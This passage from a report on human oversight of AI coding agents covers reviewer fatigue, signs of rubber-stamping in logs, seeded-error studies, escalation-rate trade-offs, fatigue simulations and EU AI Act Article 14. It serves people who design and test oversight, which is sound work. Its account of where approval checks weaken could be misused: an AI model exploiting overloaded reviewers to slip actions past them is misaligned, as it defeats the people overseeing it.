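Repetition and the number of reminders per visit predicted overrides, but the total amount of work did not. This is weaker evidence against overload than it seems, because none of the 112 clinicians rated their workload and the number of patients a year is only a rough measure of task demand. A clinician who works two frantic days a week may see fewer patients than one who works five calm days.

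Fatigue may not explain the effect of extra reminders either. Clinicians typically received about 3.2 reminders per visit. Adding one raises the number by 31%, and if each is then 30% less likely to be accepted, the clinician accepts about 8% fewer in total. Clinicians therefore accepted nearly the same number however many they received. If a doctor has time to act on only one reminder per visit, her acceptance rate will fall from a third to a quarter when she gets four reminders instead of three, even if she reads them all carefully.

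Overrides of repeated reminders are equally ambiguous, because it is often reasonable to dismiss something you have already considered. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as repeated if the same clinician saw it again for the same patient within a year, and treated repeats as a source of overload because they probably contain little new information. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, but only 52% when they had accepted it. Clinicians who had stopped reading the reminders would have no reason to treat the two so differently, although some may have been repeating their earlier choice.

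The evidence on habituation is mixed. Of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow, only one had an early peak and then a decline, and it was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal. But in a trial they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule out a similar decline, and the clinicians in Ancker's study were already receiving thousands of other reminders.

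Medicine, too, has long discussed fatigue without measuring it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three reviews reported whether overrides of alerts were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes, but they haven't yet tested this definition.

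They also argue that a tired clinician should override all kinds of alert at similar rates. If the rates differ widely between types, the cause is more likely to be poor design or misjudgment of a particular type. Claude Code users reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans, which by that reasoning is evidence against general fatigue. Users could still have become habituated to the permission box in particular.

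*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that each request an agent escalates makes its overseer slightly more likely to rubber-stamp the next. Under that assumption, asking for more approvals makes the system less safe beyond some point. The paper presents this as a modelling result, not a study of people. The medical data suggest removing uninformative repeat requests first.

### Signs in the logs

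Seeding requests takes work, so a way to detect rubber-stamping from ordinary records would be useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest four signs: review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, review times that don't rise for more complex requests, a falling rate of disagreement, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes are high.

The link between review time and complexity is probably the most useful of these. If our reviewer spends eight seconds on a one-line command and eight seconds on a forty-line script, she can't be reading both with the same care. Falling review times and falling rates of disagreement are weaker evidence, because practice also makes people faster and the agent may have improved.

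Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures tend to stop working once people are judged by them. A reviewer who knows her manager times her reviews can leave the prompt open while she reads her email. If the manager counts rejections, she can reject a few harmless requests.

The logs are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for concluding that reviewers are rubber-stamping. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also checking the quality of a sample of reviews and inserting deliberately wrong proposals to see whether reviewers catch them. It argues that if human approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy specifies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using real past requests as well. People with enough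 time and resources first establish the right answers, and the organisation then compares these with what overseers catch under their normal load. A large gap would show that working conditions matter, but not whether the cause is load, lack of time or lack of interest.

Detecting extreme rubber-stamping takes far fewer seeded requests than ranking good reviewers does. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of dangerous commands and a careless one catches 14%, about the same share as Anthropic's testers caught. If each sees ten seeded dangerous commands, the careful reviewer has less than a 1% chance of catching four or fewer, and the careless one has less than a 1% chance of catching five or more.

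## How could an organisation measure load and decide how much review to ask for?

Ten seeded requests can reveal that someone approves nearly everything, but working out how many requests a careful reviewer can handle takes a larger study. The team has to vary the number of requests and count how many dangerous ones people miss.

### A study with twenty reviewers

Suppose 20 people approve the actions of a company's coding agents. Each normally gets about 40 requests an hour and needs 45 seconds for a careful decision, which is an occupancy of 50%. For the study, the team randomly assigns each reviewer's hours to one of four volumes:

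| Requests an hour | Occupancy | Hours for the whole team | Total requests | Seeded dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 25% | 200 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 40 | 50% | 100 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 60 | 75% | 67 | 4,000 | 200 |
| 80 | 100% | 50 | 4,000 | 200 |

This takes about 21 hours per reviewer. The average is 38 requests an hour, so the team can run the study by redistributing its ordinary work. The hours range from very easy to nearly impossible so that the team can distinguish a steady decline from a sudden collapse.

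All the requests have to come from the same pool. If the team filled the busy hours by having agents ask about more trivial commands, it couldn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of easier requests.

Dangerous seeds make up 5% of the requests. That is slightly more than airports use, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share than they would in normal work. The comparison between volumes is still fair. Software places each seed at random and blocks its command even if the reviewer approves it. People outside the study should handle irreversible actions, because a reviewer who gets 80 requests an hour may well approve real mistakes too.

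The team collects several other things alongside the dangerous seeds:

| Measure | When | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests that two people have checked without time pressure | Another 5% of requests, at random positions | Shows whether reviewers lose sensitivity or change their criterion |
| "How much mental effort did the last few requests take?", from 1 to 9 | Every 20 minutes, between requests | Shows whether busier hours felt more demanding, and when |
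| Raw NASA-TLX | End of the shift | Helps separate time pressure from mental demand and frustration |
| Decision time, and whether the reviewer opened the details | Every request | Shows where reviewers save time |
| Repeated requests | Once in a quiet hour and once in a busy one, days apart | Shows whether the same person decides differently about the same request |

The NASA-TLX score is the least useful measure for choosing a volume, because the volume will usually change within a shift. The team can still check whether busier shifts have higher scores. Reviewers shouldn't learn how they did on the seeds until the study is over, because feedback can change their ratings.

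Decision times are easy to misread without seeded errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people what an agent had done. An interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully affect their accuracy. A team that recorded only speed and confidence could easily have concluded that people were also catching more errors.

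It also helps to know how a reviewer missed a problem, because someone who never opens the details of a request needs different help from someone who reads them and misses the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent on tasks with seeded defects, such as a calculation that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In 35 of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but even then they didn't always deal with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording how often people approve something without looking at the available evidence.

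The repeats are needed because approval rates can change for reasons unrelated to volume. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed agent-written code and found that their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in early reviews to 36.6% in later ones. The code may have improved. The paper tried to rule this out by checking whether the rise differed between agents, among 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent's code, but several agents could have improved at once. Repeated requests avoid this problem because they don't change. The most informative repeats are harmless requests that look alarming, such as a command to delete a folder of downloaded packages that the agent can download again.

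### Analysing the results

A single model can estimate how volume affects both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

z(probability of rejecting a request) = −c + d′ × D

D is +½ for a dangerous request and −½ for a harmless one, and z is the same function as in the earlier formulas. The team lets c and d′ differ between volumes and change during a shift. It should treat the four volumes as separate categories, because fitting a straight line across them would hide a sudden collapse between 60 and 80 requests an hour.

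The model also needs a random effect for each reviewer. This assumes that reviewers' usual sensitivity and criterion are normally distributed around the team's average, and estimates their spread. Each person sees only ten dangerous seeds at each volume, so someone who catches all ten probably isn't perfect. The model therefore moves that person's estimate towards the average. It should also let the effect of volume vary between reviewers, since some will cope better with a busy hour. The seeds need a random effect too, because some are harder to spot.

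*Looks Fine to Me* used a simpler method, ordinary logistic regression with margins of error that allow for several answers from the same person. This method can estimate an average effect, but not how much reviewers differ.

### How many seeded requests?

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of dangerous seeds in quiet hours and 80% in busy ones. The number of seeds needed at each volume to detect this difference is

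(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

or about 200. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Smaller differences take far more seeds. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the same formula gives about 680 at each volume.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but 19 decisions by one careful reviewer tell the team less than 19 decisions by different people. If each reviewer judges m seeds, the team has to multiply the number by

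1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in catches that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. Here is what happens if ρ is 0.05 and the team uses different people for quiet and busy hours:

| Reviewers at each volume | Seeds per reviewer | Seeds at each volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 7 | 280 |
| 20 | 19 | 380 |
| 10 | No number is enough | – |

With ten people in each group, more seeds give a better picture of those ten but don't remove chance differences between the groups. If everybody works at every volume instead, each reviewer serves as their own comparison, and lasting differences between reviewers mostly cancel out. Volume may still affect some people more than others, so 200 seeds per volume is a minimum. Before the study starts, the team can simulate it with plausible numbers to see how many more seeds it needs, and should choose its main comparison,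 for instance 40 against 80 requests an hour.

### From a curve to an escalation rate

The study produces a catch rate for each volume. To choose an escalation rate, the team also needs to know how well its software picks out the actions worth asking about.

Suppose the agents take 80 actions an hour for each reviewer, and a filter ranks the actions by risk. Of every 100 dangerous actions, the riskiest quarter of the ranking contains 70, the riskiest half 90 and the riskiest three-quarters 97. With invented catch rates, the result might be:

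| Share escalated | Requests an hour | Dangerous actions the reviewer sees | Catch rate | Caught | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 20 | 70 | 90% | 63 | 37 |
| 50% | 40 | 90 | 88% | 79 | 21 |
| 75% | 60 | 97 | 80% | 78 | 22 |
| 100% | 80 | 100 | 55% | 55 | 45 |

Going from 50% to 75% shows the reviewer seven more dangerous actions, and she catches between five and six of them. But she also misses about seven others that she would have caught at 50%. The difference between 79 and 78 is too small to matter, so the team should choose 50%, which takes a third less of her time.

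*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that an escalation percentage isn't an operating policy unless it comes with the expected number of cases people will have to handle. If the agents in the example double their output, escalating 50% means 80 requests an hour, and the catch rate falls to 55%. A limit on requests per hour is therefore safer than a percentage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for each risk level. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

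A better filter can also save a lot of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second system's mistakes may have been easier to predict, so that people spent less time reviewing work that was already right.

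The catch rates will change once the team starts to use them. If reviewers see only the riskier half of the requests, dangerous ones will be more common, and reviewers will probably reject them more readily. But each request may take longer than 45 seconds to review. The team should therefore repeat a smaller version of the study at its chosen rate.

### Simulations of tired reviewers

Nobody seems to have published such a curve for people who approve agents' actions, so researchers have assumed one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse:

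reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews so far − capacity)

With a capacity of 25 reviews, the 45th review is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 60% reliable, and reliability reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. A filter based on fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and the simulated reviewer checked the actions that scored above a threshold.

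| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan left out fatigue and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total loss was to escalate almost everything. Including fatigue reverses that result, but the paper acknowledges that this is only because Turan assumed reviewers perform worse as they tire.

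The result also depends on one person doing all the reviews without a rest. By the same formula, five people, each with a capacity of 25, could split the 125 actions and catch every dangerous one. One person could also catch them all if a break after every 25 reviews fully restored their capacity. On these assumptions, cutting the escalation rate is the best policy only for a team that can't add reviewers or breaks.

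The data are artificial in other ways. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, and classed about two-thirds of them that way. To show that reviewers disagree about risk, Turan had three AI personas label the same actions. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. The personas' agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this may reflect differences in their instructions more than how much human reviewers would disagree.

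FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues designed, gives each case to either a person or an AI classifier. It decides based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session, instead of using a fixed threshold. The researchers trained it on simulated sessions in which it earned a reward for every correct answer. They also set a minimum and maximum share of cases for the person, and increased the penalty for going outside those limits until the system stayed within them.

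The simulated experts become more accurate at first, then less accurate as they tire. In one example, for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases, then falls to 85% around the 38th and about 73% by the 60th, with a minimum of 70%. Someone using FALCON would therefore want to save the expert's most accurate period for cases that are hard for the AI.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, measuring average accuracy across different splits of the work between person and AI. FALCON beat the best alternative by 3.0 points on one set and by 0.9 to 1.5 on the others. In a further test with new simulated experts, it led by 4.2 points when the experts tired quickly and by 2.5 when they hardly tired. We would expect roughly this pattern, because the researchers built fatigue into the simulation and the other methods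 ignored it.

FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, chose among simulated annotators by mood and fatigue, and assumed that fatigue reduced their performance by 2% or 4%. All three simulations show how a team could use a fatigue curve. To use one safely, the team would need to build it from its own reviewers' data, measuring sensitivity and criterion separately.

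### Breaks, rotation and limits

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes watches among several people. They cite earlier research for these remedies but don't test them on people who oversee agents. The closest evidence comes from the exam raters who were most accurate when a six-hour shift was split into three sessions, and from the mammogram readers whose willingness to call women back partly recovered after a break. Neither group had to remember what several agents were doing.

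A break can also make the rest of the hour harder. Suppose our reviewer has a quota of 56 requests an hour. At 45 seconds each, they take 42 minutes, which is an occupancy of 70%. If her manager gives her a ten-minute break but doesn't change the quota, she has to do the same work in 50 minutes, and her occupancy rises to 84%. To keep it at 70%, the manager has to cut the quota to about 47.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break. If a single miss were enough, the timing of breaks would be close to random, because a reviewer who catches 80% of seeds has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five even if her attention never changes. Scheduling breaks at fixed times is simpler.

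Rotation could mean moving people to a different job or having them do the same job without AI. The second kind may also preserve skills, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving some decisions for people to make themselves. Rotation is meant to reduce load, but someone who takes over six half-finished agent tasks has to work out what each agent is doing, which adds load. It is probably better to rotate when the tasks finish than at a fixed time.

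The evidence for workload limits is a little better. Radiologists made more serious errors on busier days, though those days may also have had harder cases. The 70% occupancy rule is a reasonable starting point for a team that has no curve of its own.

### What measurement costs

The study records what each reviewer decided, how long they took and when they were struggling. Mitchell and colleagues warn that organisations could reuse such data to evaluate performance. A manager might well use the study's records to decide whom to dismiss, even though ten seeds per volume are far too few to rank people.

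The team can reduce this risk without damaging the analysis. To fit the random effects, it needs a code for each reviewer but not a name. Someone outside the reviewers' management could hold the list matching codes to names and delete it afterwards. Managers could see results only for the whole team. With 20 reviewers, working hours alone may identify people, so managers shouldn't get the raw records either. The team should tell reviewers beforehand what it records and that some requests are tests, but not which ones.

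Paying per decision can also distort the measurements. At 50 cents a decision, a reviewer who takes 45 seconds earns $40 an hour, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $90. If a reviewer skims in busy hours, researchers can't tell whether she is overloaded or speeding up to earn more from the extra work. Hourly pay avoids this. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove volume targets and reward good oversight.

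Rewarding good oversight is difficult. On her morning figures, our reviewer catches 80% of dangerous requests and rejects 10% of harmless ones. If she gets a bonus for catching seeds, she can earn it by becoming more suspicious. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of −0.5, she would catch 94% of the seeds but reject 29% of harmless requests. A bonus for quick approvals would encourage her to be less suspicious.

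Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Each person in the study sees 40 dangerous ones, so a pool of 40 would be enough to avoid repeats, but a larger pool is safer because reviewers may tell each other about the seeds they've seen. The team can add new seeds halfway through. If reviewers catch a much higher share of the old seeds than of equally difficult new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones. At the end, the team can ask people to guess which requests were seeds.

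Testing people during real work is risky. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to see whether people notice, but only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. This limit makes sense for AESIA's example, an insulin pump that suggests a dose to a doctor. The risk is smaller in an approval system, which can block a seeded command (a wrong one planted as a test) after the reviewer accepts it. But a reviewer who rejects the command may still warn a colleague or stop other work because of it. The software should therefore reveal that a command was seeded as soon as someone is about to act on it, even though this gives away the test.

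### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and credit scoring, but a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention workload or fatigue, so it doesn't require companies to measure either.

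The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. EU lawmakers postponed the rules to these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only the quality management standard had been published. The human oversight standard was still in development, so it could yet specify a load measure.

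AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14 doesn't name one either. It proposes forced errors to test whether people rely on the system too much, but it doesn't suggest varying the workload to see when they start to. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The number of requests a reviewer gets per hour is part of that context, and the organisation using the system usually sets it.

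AESIA also advises that in high-risk uses a person should usually validate every action, even when there are many. An organisation that follows this advice can't reduce its reviewers' load by sending them fewer actions. If it finds in its own study that reviewers stop catching errors above 40 requests an hour, it has to hire more reviewers or slow the system down.
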